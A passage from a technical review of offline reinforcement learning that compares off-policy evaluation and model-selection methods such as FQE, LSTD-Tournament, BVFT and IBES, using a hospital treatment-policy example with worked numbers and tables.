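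*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) describes normalising and capping the weights as two common ways to reduce swings in the estimate. Capping biases the estimate, and someone has to choose the cap. The paper also notes that probability ratios are hard to use with continuous actions such as doses, because a policy that gives one exact dose would almost never match the log.

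Another remedy weights single steps instead of whole episodes. It uses the ratio $w(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$, whose maximum is the coverage coefficient $C_\pi$, and estimates the return as the average of $w(s,a)\,r$ divided by $1-\gamma$. This avoids the product over steps, but the ratio is unknown, and learning it usually means solving an optimisation problem that Paine and colleagues describe as difficult without good regularisation.

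Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) needs no weights. It learns the action values of a fixed policy by repeated regression, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, write out:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_Q \;\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_{k-1}(s',a')\big)^2\Big], \qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

Each regression fits $Q_k$ while holding the previous round's value, $Q_{k-1}$, fixed. Otherwise, the randomness in $s'$ would affect both sides of the regression and bias the result. After the last round, the estimated return is the average of $Q$ over patients' starting states and the policy's first actions.

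The main weakness of FQE is extrapolation error, since the standard method has no penalty for actions that the log covers poorly. The estimates can grow without limit. In their tests, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues rejected any policy whose estimate exceeded the highest possible return by more than 100. This rule removes policies with extreme estimates but misses smaller overestimates.

A doubly robust estimate starts from a fitted value function and uses importance weights to correct it. Working backwards from the end of each episode, with $\hat J_H=0$, it calculates

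$$\hat J_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat J_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and then averages $\hat J_0$ over the log. The estimate is right on average if either the ratios or the fitted values are correct. Good fitted values also reduce the noise, because the weights multiply small prediction errors instead of whole returns. But the weights still build up over the episode, and an error of 0.1 with a weight of a million is still 100,000. Paine and colleagues expect little benefit where both importance sampling and value or model estimates are poor.

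Model-based evaluation learns transition probabilities and rewards from the log, simulates $m$ episodes with the candidate policy, and averages their returns:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(\hat s_{j,t},\hat a_{j,t}).$$

Simulating more episodes reduces the noise but not the bias from a wrong model. The bias is especially misleading if the hospital trained its policies in the same model, since the least conservative policy may rank first by exploiting the model's errors. Some methods reduce this risk by using a probability distribution over models instead of a single one.

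### When FQE ranked policies well

Paine and colleagues gave the first large test of choosing hyperparameters from logs. They used ten simulated tasks in basic control, robot-arm manipulation and humanoid movement, some of them with camera images as input. For each task they trained 256 policies with three algorithms:

- Behaviour cloning (64 policies) imitates the logged actions.
- Critic-regularised regression, or CRR (128 policies), also imitates them but favours those with high estimated values.
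- D4PG (64 policies), an online algorithm, maximises estimated value with no pull towards the data.

The settings varied network size, learning rate and training time, and CRR also had two values of a weighting parameter. Conservatism therefore varied mainly between algorithms, so the study provides less evidence on how to choose its strength within a single algorithm.

The researchers ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value. They compared that value with several statistics computed from the log, using action values either from training or from FQE. The best statistic was the average estimated value at the start of an episode, using FQE. For behaviour cloning and CRR, its rank correlation with the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks. Statistics based on how well the values separated successful from unsuccessful episodes did worse, even though the researchers chose the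 best-performing success threshold. The average one-step error in the value function did poorly.

Nearly all the value estimates from training were too high, most of all for D4PG and least for behaviour cloning. On the humanoid tasks, these estimates made D4PG's policies look the best when they were the worst. FQE reduced the errors considerably but still overestimated D4PG's policies on the humanoid tasks and ranked them inaccurately. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) similarly reports that, on most of its datasets, choosing the policy with the highest value or the smallest one-step error on the training data led to a very bad policy.

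The favourable results therefore apply mostly to policies that stay close to the data. A hospital choosing a conservatism parameter also has to compare these policies with ones that stray further from the data, and policies whose values are overestimated may then rank first. In Paine and colleagues' study, such overestimation made the rank correlation across all three algorithms low on the humanoid tasks.

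A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice either, as Kurenkov and Kolesnikov warn. Suppose one policy scores 90 and nine others score between 42 and 50. An estimator that swaps the top two but ranks the rest correctly has a rank correlation of 0.99, yet choosing its top policy loses 40 points. An estimator that puts the best policy first and reverses the other nine has a correlation of −0.45 and loses nothing. Paine and colleagues also measured how far the best of the five top-ranked policies fell short of the best overall, and the gap was often close to zero for behaviour cloning and CRR. But finding the best of those five would mean running them in the real environment.

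### The test on Atari games

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues used CQL to train 90 policies for each of two Atari video games, varying the conservatism parameter and the number of training steps, and evaluated them with FQE on five datasets. In their results, the Kendall rank correlation between FQE's ranking of the policies and the correct ranking was 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout. This coefficient is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so, ignoring ties, FQE ordered about 56 per cent of pairs correctly in Seaquest and 51 per cent in Breakout, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

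The paper reports one coefficient per game, computed across all 450 combinations of policy and dataset. Generally higher FQE estimates on one dataset than on another would lower this coefficient, even if FQE ranked policies well within each dataset. In a separate experiment that is closer to a hospital's problem, the researchers sampled a million transitions per game, trained CQL policies on half of them and used the other half to select a policy. Over five repetitions, neither FQE nor their own method based on Bellman errors consistently beat a random choice, and FQE's results varied widely.

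Other studies disagree about how well such estimates work. In *NeoRL* (2021), the policy with the highest FQE estimate scored below the average candidate on all nine of the benchmark's tasks. A random choice with an even chance of beating the average on each task would fall below it on all nine only once in 512 attempts, so FQE appears to have favoured bad policies. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) found that OPE scores correlated with true scores on three other Atari games, though far from perfectly. Its 210 policies per game came from six algorithms and varied widely in quality, which makes ranking easier.

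Coverage explains part of the disagreement. On small control problems where the data covered every candidate policy, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues found that FQE chose nearly the best one once it had about 1,000 episodes. They didn't control coverage in the Atari data. They proved that, in the worst case, choosing a policy is as hard as evaluating one.

### Choosing the estimator

FQE requires choosing a network, a learning rate and a number of training steps. Paine and colleagues took these from an existing CRR program, with 250,000 training steps and a learning rate of 0.0001 for every task. They tested only the number of steps, and only on the basic control tasks, where it made little difference in most cases. They left how to choose the other settings as an open problem. Model-based estimates and learned weights require similar choices, so using OPE to select a conservatism parameter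 means tuning the OPE method instead.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, address this second problem. For a fixed policy, suppose FQE runs with different settings have produced value functions $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$. The task is to find the one closest to the true value function $Q^\pi$, using transitions kept out of the FQE runs. For each transition, a candidate has a one-step error

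$$e_i = Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi),$$

where $Q_i(s',\pi)$ is the average value over the policy's actions in $s'$. For the true value function, this error averages zero for every state and action. Squaring individual errors doesn't measure departures from zero fairly, because the square also includes random variation in $s'$. LSTD-Tournament, named after least-squares temporal differences, averages before it removes the sign:

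$$\mathcal L(Q_i) = \max_{k}\left|\frac1n\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} Q_k(s,a)\,e_i\right|.$$

The method multiplies each candidate's errors by every candidate's values in turn, records the largest average in absolute size, and selects the candidate for which this is smallest. The multiplication helps detect errors that would otherwise cancel out. For example, suppose two equally common cases have true values of 0.5 and 0.7, with no later decisions, and the two candidates are the true function and one that swaps these values. The second candidate's errors average 0.2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second, so they cancel. Multiplying them by either candidate's values gives an average of 0.02 in absolute size, while the true function's average is zero.

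The rule comes from a method for linear models. Given two candidates, one of which is correct, the true function is a linear combination of the pair, with weights of 1 and 0. Let $\phi=(Q_i,Q_{i^*})$, where $Q_{i^*}$ is the correct candidate, and

$$A_{i,i^*}=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\phi(s,a)\,(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',\pi))^\top\big].$$

If this matrix is invertible for every wrong candidate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated return is at most

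$$\max_{i\ne i^*}\frac{24V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^*})}\sqrt{\frac{\log(8m/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the matrix's smallest singular value. The theorem assumes independent transitions and a correct function among the candidates. With 15 candidates, 3,200 transitions, $V_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 1.13 even if $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1. Returns in this problem lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is vacuous. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.1, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 41 million transitions.

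To test the method, Liu, Zhao and colleagues built 15 versions of a hopping-robot simulation with different gravity, and another 15 with different amounts of random noise. They treated one version as the real environment, so they knew which candidate was correct. They then collected 3,200 transitions from it and used each selection method to choose the version that best predicted the returns of several target policies. To calculate a candidate's value for a logged state and action, they averaged the returns of 128 episodes simulated from that point. This doesn't use FQE, so unstable training can't affect the comparison.

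LSTD-Tournament performed well and reliably, while other methods sometimes did better but failed badly when the real environment changed. All methods did worst when the candidates differed by an intermediate amount, since the right candidate is easy to identify when they are very different and a wrong choice does little harm when they are very similar. Errors generally grew as the data covered the target policy less well or as the candidates moved further from the real environment. The candidates in the main test always included the correct one, which a hospital can't ensure.

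The same paper considers choosing among models of the environment. A common rule is to pick the model whose simulated next states are closest to the logged ones, but this favours models with too little randomness. Suppose changes in a patient's blood pressure follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A correct simulator's random predictions differ from the logged changes by 11.3 on average, while a wrong simulator that always predicts no change differs by only 8.0. Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead use all the candidate models to predict what the one-step target should be, find the prediction that best fits the log, and compare each model's values with it. Their methods avoided the worst failures of the common rule. To their surprise, LSTD-Tournament was generally even more reliable, although it used less information.

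Its bound becomes weak when two candidates are nearly proportional to each other, as FQE runs with similar settings may be. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, therefore multiply the errors by differences between candidates, $h_{ij}=Q_i-Q_j$. If $Q_j$ is close to the truth, $h_{ij}$ is close to the error in $Q_i$. Their pairwise Bellman validation (PBV) gives each pair the score

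$$\left|\frac1n\sum h_{ij}\,e_i\right| - \frac14\left|\frac1n\sum h_{ij}(s,a)\big(h_{ij}(s,a)-\gamma h_{ij}(s',\pi)\big)\right|$$

and picks the candidate whose highest score is lowest. The second term limits the influence of bad candidates when none is exactly right. The table shows the average error in the estimated return, again with 3,200 transitions. The last column divides the error by the range of true returns among the policies in each environment.

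| Method | Hopping robot | Hopping robot, poor coverage | DeepOPE benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

PBV clearly outperforms LSTD-Tournament on the hopping robot but not on DeepOPE, where the candidates were 60 real FQE runs for each policy. The average error on DeepOPE was about 60 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies. This average doesn't show whether the selectors failed to pick good candidates or all the candidates were poor. Estimates with errors this large would rank policies reliably only if the errors were similar for every policy.

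These methods also need tuning, though the problem is smaller. A version of PBV with importance weights avoids one of the method's assumptions, but the researchers had to choose a cap on the weights, a minimum effective sample size and a parameter that evens out the weights. A hospital comparing 20 conservatism settings would have to choose which FQE settings to try, and trying ten for each policy would take 200 FQE runs.

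### Estimating cost when violations are rare

A cost budget makes accuracy more important, because the hospital has to compare each estimate with a fixed limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in estimated reward do no harm if they preserve the order of the actions, but underestimating cost can lead to an unsafe policy.

Costs are also harder to estimate because violations are usually rare. Suppose the log contains 10,000 stays under the physicians' own policy, 80 per cent of patients survive, and one stay in 1,000 includes an excessive dose. The standard error for survival is 0.4 percentage points, or 0.5 per cent of the estimate. The log contains only about ten excessive doses, so the standard error for their rate is about 32 per cent of the estimate. For the candidate that gives treatment A 90 per cent of the time over five decisions, the effective sample size is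 843. If its violation rate is the same, a sample of that size would contain less than one violation on average, and the standard error would be larger than the rate.

If the log contains no violations, importance sampling estimates a cost of zero for every policy, because every term in the sum is zero. FQE learns only from zeros, so it also estimates zero unless it extrapolates badly. Careful physicians may produce such a log by avoiding the treatments that a new policy would try. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies logs without unsafe examples and adds a written description of the safety rule, because the data can't show what is unsafe.

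Training with cost estimates can make the errors worse. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that algorithms reusing data from earlier policies significantly underestimated cost, so the trained policies exceeded their cost limits. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also list biased cost estimates among the causes of violations. Both studies concern online learning. For offline training, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids OPE on the grounds that the estimates are highly unstable.

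A simple selection rule would discard every policy whose estimated cost might exceed the budget, then choose the remaining policy with the highest estimated reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses a related test during training. It trains several cost estimators, uses them to calculate an upper confidence bound on cost, and compares the bound with the budget to decide what the next update should optimise. The bound protects only against errors on which the estimators disagree.

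Rare violations also limit how much such a rule can achieve. Suppose the budget is 0.2 per cent of stays. The physicians' own policy passes, because ten violations in 10,000 stays give an upper 95 per cent bound of about 0.17 per cent. If the 90 per cent policy's 843 effective stays contained no violation, treating them as ordinary stays would give a bound of about 0.36 per cent, and the policy would fail even if it were perfectly safe. Using the estimate alone is no better, because a single violation during a stay with treatment A throughout would have a weight of 18.9 and raise the estimated rate by 0.19 percentage points, almost the whole budget, while one during a stay with only B would add almost nothing.

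## Why choosing from logs is hard in the worst case, and selection by Bellman error

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that choosing a policy can be as hard as evaluating one. They show that anyone with a reliable way to choose between policies could use it to estimate a policy's value from the same log.

### Turning selection into evaluation

Suppose a hospital wants to know the survival rate $J(\pi)$ under a policy $\pi$, and has a selection method that reliably picks the better of two policies. The hospital adds an imaginary decision at the start of each stay. One option ends the stay with a reward $r$, which the hospital sets. The other gives no immediate reward and continues the stay under $\pi$.

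This creates two candidate policies. One takes the reward and has value exactly $r$, while the other follows $\pi$ and has value $J(\pi)$. The hospital knows what both options do, so it can add as many rows about the imaginary decision as the method needs. The rest of the log stays the same.

The selection method guarantees only that, with probability at least $1-\delta'$, the chosen policy's value is within $\varepsilon'$ of the better one's. Then $J(\pi)\le r+\varepsilon'$ if it picks the reward, and $J(\pi)\ge r-\varepsilon'$ if it picks $\pi$. The hospital can therefore start with $r$ at 0.5 and halve the range of possible values with each query. The table shows the search when the true survival rate is 0.72 and $\varepsilon'$ is 0.04.

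| Query | $r$ | Method picks | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | $\pi$ | 0.500 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.750 | $\pi$ | 0.750 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | reward | 0.750 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.813 | reward | 0.750 to 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.781 | reward | 0.750 to 0.781 |

The second choice is wrong, but the guarantee allows it because 0.72 is within 0.04 of 0.75. The search stops once the range is no wider than $\varepsilon'$. The estimate is the midpoint of that range, 0.766, which is 0.046 too high. The error can exceed $1.5\varepsilon'$, or 0.06 here, only if a query fails. If each of the five queries has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of a larger error is at most 5 per cent.

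A log large enough to select policies to within 0.04 is therefore also large enough to evaluate one to within 0.06. If evaluation needs a million stays, at least one of the selection queries must need about as many.

Conversely, if the hospital can estimate every candidate's value to within $\varepsilon/2$, the policy with the highest estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. For 20 candidates and a total failure probability of 5 per cent, each estimate may fail with probability 0.25 per cent. Under a bound like Hoeffding's, this takes about 1.8 times as much data as evaluating one policy to the same accuracy with a failure probability of 5 per cent.

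### The exponential lower bound

Evaluation can be extremely expensive, so selection can be too. Liu and colleagues show that, with $A$ actions and $H$ steps, any method that reliably selects a policy to within $\varepsilon$ of the best needs on the order of

$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes in the worst case. With two treatments, 11 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 100,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 21 steps it is about 100 million.

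The proof uses a chain of decisions. At each one, only the treatment that physicians choose least often lets the patient continue, and any other treatment leads to a state with no further reward. The only reward comes at the end of the chain, and the policy under evaluation always continues. One stay in 1,024 reaches the end of a ten-decision chain if physicians choose equally between two treatments, and one in 10 billion does if they choose the rarer treatment 10 per cent of the time.

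Suppose the survival rate at the end of the chain is either 50 or 30 per cent. With equal choices, the inequality used in the proof implies that the hospital needs at least 19,000 stays to estimate the policy's value to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Only about 18 of those stays contain any information about that value.

Selection is not always this hard. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, even if their common value is impossible to estimate. The chain is also an extreme case of poor coverage, since the policy reaches the last state 1,024 times as often as the physicians do. Jiang and Xie describe a problem in which every action leads back to the same state. If the data were collected by choosing between two actions at random, a policy that always takes the same one has a coverage coefficient of only 2, however long the episode. Importance sampling still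 fails on long episodes, but a method that uses the shared state needs only a moderate amount of data.

FQE needs suitable functions to fit as well as good coverage. Its estimates can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter family of functions that contains the true answer. The standard remedy is to assume completeness, which means that whenever a round of regression starts from a function in the family, the correct result of that round is also in the family. With completeness and good coverage of every candidate, FQE can select a policy without exponentially many episodes. A hospital can't fully check either condition from its log.

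### Bellman error and noisy outcomes

Another approach is to examine the value functions that training has already produced. If such a function, $Q$, is the optimal value function $Q^*$, it satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=(\mathcal TQ)(s,a), \qquad (\mathcal TQ)(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\mid s,a\big].$$

The Bellman error is $Q-\mathcal TQ$, and only $Q^*$ has zero error everywhere. Selection by Bellman error picks the candidate with the smallest average squared error on the log. The equation $Q=\mathcal TQ$ contains a maximum over actions, so this method checks whether a candidate is optimal. LSTD-Tournament and PBV, discussed above, use a similar equation without the maximum to check the value function of one fixed policy.

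The log contains only one next state for each row, while $\mathcal TQ$ is an average over all the next states that could have followed. A simple estimate squares the one-step error, also called the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

and averages the squares. This adds the random variation in $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ to the squared Bellman error.

Suppose half of treated patients stabilise and survive, while the other half worsen and die. The only reward is 1 for survival, and there is no discounting. The correct values are 0.5 before treatment, 1 for a stabilised patient and 0 for one who worsens. A second candidate has values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 for the same three states. Each stay adds one row to the log for the treatment and one for the final outcome.

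| Candidate | Squared one-step error, first row | Squared one-step error, second row | Average | Average squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Flatter values | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.085 | 0.080 |

The simple estimate picks the wrong function, and more data would not change that. The correct function has a large error in the first row because it distinguishes between patients who stabilise and those who worsen, and nobody could predict which would happen.

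In supervised learning, label noise adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With Bellman error, the amount added depends on the candidate's own values for the next state, which can bias the ranking. A simulator could remove this bias by drawing two independent next states from the same starting point, but a hospital can't treat the same patient twice from the same condition.

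### Two ways to average out the noise

Xie and Jiang developed the theory of the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), which averages over similar rows, and Zhang and Jiang (2021) turned it into a practical method in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. To test candidate $Q_i$ against $Q_j$, BVFT puts two rows in the same group if $Q_i$ gives them the same value and $Q_j$ does too. In each group, it averages $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$ and compares the result with $Q_i$'s value for that group. A candidate's score is its largest root-mean-square difference against any $Q_j$, and BVFT picks the candidate with the lowest score.

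In the example, all the treatment rows belong to one group because both candidates give them 0.5. The correct function gives half the next states a value of 1 and half a value of 0, so the group average is 0.5 and the error averages out to zero. The second candidate still has errors of 0.4 for stabilised and worsened patients. Its score is 0.28, compared with zero for the correct function.

Real value functions rarely give the same value twice, so BVFT has to round the values. If they lie between 0 and 1, rounding to the nearest tenth allows at most 121 groups, however many states the problem has. With 50,000 rows, each group would have over 400 rows on average. Rounding to the nearest thousandth allows about a million groups, so most rows would be in a group of their own and BVFT would behave like the simple squared error. Rounding too coarsely groups together rows that have different true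 values.

Zhang and Jiang try several levels of rounding and keep the one with the lowest score. They reason that noise raises the score when groups are small, while combining unlike rows raises it when groups are large, so the lowest score should lie in between. In their experiments, this rule did almost as well as the best fixed level chosen with hindsight. But someone still has to list the levels to try, and Liu and colleagues point out that Zhang and Jiang's code uses different lists for different environments.

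Identifiable Bellman error selection (IBES), by Liu and colleagues, uses regression instead of groups. For each candidate, it trains a neural network $g(s,a)$ to predict the one-step error $\delta$. The network can learn the predictable part of $\delta$, which is the Bellman error with its sign reversed, but not the random part. IBES then estimates the average squared Bellman error as

$$\frac1n\sum\big[\delta^2-(\delta-g)^2\big]=\frac1n\sum\big[2g\delta-g^2\big].$$

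This is the total squared error minus the part that $g$ couldn't predict. In the example, with enough data, the network would learn 0 for every row under the correct function, so the estimate would be 0. For the flatter function, it would learn 0 before treatment, 0.4 for stabilised patients and −0.4 for those who worsen, which gives the correct estimate of 0.08.

An older correction predicts $\mathcal TQ$ instead of the Bellman error. Liu and colleagues expect errors to be easier to predict, because a good candidate's Bellman errors are close to zero everywhere, so a small network can represent them. $\mathcal TQ$, however, may be complicated even when the candidate is perfect.

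Training $g$ in IBES is an ordinary supervised problem because the target $\delta$ stays fixed, so held-out error can be used to choose the hyperparameters. For each candidate, the experiments compared networks with 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units and kept the one that best predicted $\delta$ on held-out rows. Held-out error doesn't work as a check on FQE as a whole because each round of regression has a new target, and small errors in each round may add up to a bad value function.

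Cross-validation can therefore find a good estimate of the Bellman error without running any policy, but it can't show whether the policy with the smallest error is a good one.

### Experiments with different amounts of data

Zhang and Jiang tested BVFT on five Atari games and four simple control problems. In each run, they sampled 10 or 15 candidates and usually used 50,000 transitions to choose between them. BVFT almost always did much better than the simple squared error, even on two control problems with no randomness in the next state. The simple estimate has no bias in those problems, so removing noise can't fully explain BVFT's advantage.

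On Atari, BVFT did about as well as FQE while using roughly a twentieth of the data. FQE usually needed about a million transitions and became much worse with fewer. The comparison is only approximate because Zhang and Jiang had no offline way to choose FQE's network, so they used the design that had produced the best policy in one of the games.

No method that used the original value functions consistently beat random ranking on simulated robots with continuous actions. In these tasks, one network chooses actions and another estimates their values, and the policy often becomes good long before the value estimates do. Zhang and Jiang then used FQE, with a million transitions, to fit a new value function for each policy. This greatly improved BVFT's choices, but ranking the policies by FQE alone worked equally well. BVFT was more useful for choosing among several FQE runs with different settings,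 where it matched or beat the best single setting.

Liu and colleagues tested conservatism settings more directly. They trained 90 CQL policies on 300 episodes, using five values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and different networks, learning rates and training times. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum, plus random versions of both in which the previous action sometimes repeated. They measured the loss from choosing a policy offline as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates.

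With enough data, all the Bellman-error methods reached the same performance, but IBES needed much less data than the version that predicted $\mathcal TQ$. A fixed network of 32 units did badly on the random tasks even with large samples, and a fixed network of 256 units needed more data than IBES, which chose the network size.

In these tests, BVFT behaved much like the simple squared error, unlike in Zhang and Jiang's experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rounding was too fine. If so, BVFT's automatic choice of rounding is less reliable than the original results implied.

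IBES often did slightly better than FQE on small samples. It improved when the data included episodes from a nearly optimal policy as well as from the candidates, which its theory requires. When FQE failed, it had often greatly overestimated the value of one candidate. Liu and colleagues therefore used FQE to find the ten most promising policies and IBES to choose one of them. The combination did consistently well and beat either method alone, although they tested it only on these small problems.

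### Small errors and bad policies

Even a perfect measurement of Bellman error on the log can lead to a bad choice. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $\mathcal T^\pi$ be the same operator as $\mathcal T$ but with the policy's own actions in place of the maximum. Jiang and Xie give an exact relation between the errors and the policy's value:

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-(\mathcal T^\pi Q)(s,a)\big],$$

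where $\hat J(\pi)$ is the value that $Q$ predicts. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits, not those in the log.

Suppose treatment is a single decision, so there is no next state. A candidate assigns the correct value of 0.5 to a common treatment and 0.9 to a treatment that no physician has used. The candidate has no error on the log, and its policy gives everyone the untested treatment. If that treatment's true value is 0.1, the prediction is 0.8 too high.

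The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ also makes small errors important. At $\gamma=0.99$, an average overestimate of 0.01 per step inflates the predicted return by 1. For selection, Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the loss relative to the best candidate of

$$2H\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ is at least as large as the smallest average squared Bellman error among the candidates, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error from selecting with limited data. $C$ bounds the coverage coefficients of all the candidates and of the optimal policy. Suppose there are 20 steps, $C$ is 10 and the best candidate's typical error is 0.01, so $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}=0.0001$. Even with unlimited data for selection, the bound is 1.26, which is uninformative for a survival rate because a survival rate cannot exceed 1.

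Bellman error also depends on the scale of the values, even when scale doesn't affect the policy. Liu and colleagues give the example of $Q=100Q^*$, which ranks every action correctly and therefore gives an optimal policy, but has a huge Bellman error. Selection by Bellman error would pick a noisy copy of $Q^*$ instead, even if the noise changed some of the choices. If $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average reward, the Bellman error of $cQ^*$ is $(c-1)\bar r(s,a)$ for any $c\ge0$. The error is therefore 99 times the average reward at $c=100$, but only equal to it in magnitude at $c=0$, where the function is zero everywhere and ranks all treatments equally.

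This bias towards small values appeared in the Atari test, where IBES didn't consistently beat a random choice. In Breakout, when all the candidates came from the first half of training, IBES tended to pick those with the fewest training steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small values of those candidates, since none of the candidates was close to optimal. IBES did better with candidates from later in training. A hospital would struggle to tell which situation it was in, because it usually can't check whether any candidate is nearly optimal.

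### Value functions that are too low on purpose

Conservatism creates a similar problem because, by design, it moves value estimates away from the Bellman equation. In pessimistic value iteration, for example, the Bellman error equals the subtracted penalty, apart from estimation error, so selecting for the smallest error favours weak penalties.

Selection by Bellman error can go wrong in the example with 100 patients on treatment A and four on B, where the scores were $0.50-0.1k$ for A and $0.70-0.5k$ for B. Suppose the true means are 0.50 and 0.30, so A is better, and the hospital somehow knows each score's exact Bellman error, which is the score minus the true mean because there is only one decision. The table gives the average squared error, weighted by the number of patients.

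| $k$ | Score for A | Score for B | Average squared error | Treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.0062 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.0031 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.0038 | A |
| 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.0161 | A |

The error is lowest at $k = 0.4$, where the rule still gives everyone the worse treatment. Raising $k$ to 0.6 corrects the choice but makes A's score less accurate, and A has 25 times B's weight. The cautious setting of 1.22 also makes the right choice but has the largest error in the table.

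Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value doesn't solve the problem either, because a lower $k$ always raises both scores. Zhang and Jiang note that this rule would make sense if every prediction were a lower bound on the policy's return. But pessimistic training doesn't always guarantee this, particularly when the functions it fits suit the problem poorly. In their main experiments, the rule worked well on some tasks and failed badly on others, and tests with CQL on Atari gave similar results.

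A hospital can avoid comparing the penalised values by fitting a new, unpenalised value function for each policy, as Zhang and Jiang did with FQE. This keeps the training penalty out of the test but brings back FQE's problems with rare actions. Zhang and Jiang suggest that BVFT needs its own form of pessimism when coverage is very poor. They leave its design open because BVFT's groups change with each pair of candidates, so a state may have plenty of data in one comparison and hardly any in another.

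### What model selection can guarantee

Theorists study how well a model selection method can do when nobody knows in advance which family of functions suits the problem. An oracle inequality guarantees that the method does nearly as well as it would if the right family were known. In supervised learning, holding out some of the data is often enough to obtain this guarantee.

Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, studied problems with a single decision. Each family $k$ predicts reward as a weighted sum of $d_k$ features, and a pessimistic algorithm uses it to learn a policy. Up to logarithms and constants, the policy's loss relative to any comparison policy $\pi$ is at most

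$$\epsilon_k+\sqrt{\frac{d_k}{n}}\;c_k(\pi).$$

The approximation error $\epsilon_k$ measures how badly the family fits the true rewards. The square root measures how much data the family needs. The factor $c_k(\pi)$ is larger when the log covers $\pi$'s actions poorly.

Lee and colleagues proved that no method can always achieve the smallest of these bounds without knowing the approximation errors. For any factor $\alpha$, there are families and a log for which every method has a case where its expected loss is at least $\alpha$ times the smallest bound. This holds even if the families are nested, meaning that each one contains all the smaller ones.

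Their proof uses a log with very uneven coverage. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 patients received A and four received B. In a simple family, B's recovery rate is always 1.5 times A's, while a larger family allows any rate for B. If the simple family is right, someone who knows this can work out B's rate precisely from the patients who received A, but someone who doesn't has to check the assumption against the four patients who received B.

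The theorem doesn't apply to every set of families or every log. Lee and colleagues also found methods that work if one of the sources of error doesn't matter:

- If every family can represent the true rewards, the method can give each patient the action with the highest pessimistic value in any family. This nearly matches the best family's balance of data needs and coverage.
- If the hospital accepts a bound that depends on the worst-covered policy, it can choose a family by its prediction error on held-out data. A more complex method gives a stronger guarantee for nested families, but simple held-out testing did better on small samples in their simulations.
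- If the amount of data doesn't matter, the hospital can simply use a large enough family.

The middle option sacrifices the main theoretical benefit of conservatism, a guarantee that needs good coverage of only one good policy.

The later paper *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) gives a positive result for problems with many decisions. Its algorithm, ModBE, receives a nested series of families and looks for the smallest complete one. It compares how well smaller and larger families fit the regression targets, and rejects a smaller family if the difference is too large to be due to chance. The loss of the resulting policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as it would if the hospital had known the right family from the start. BVFT's bound shrinks only as $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead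 of four.

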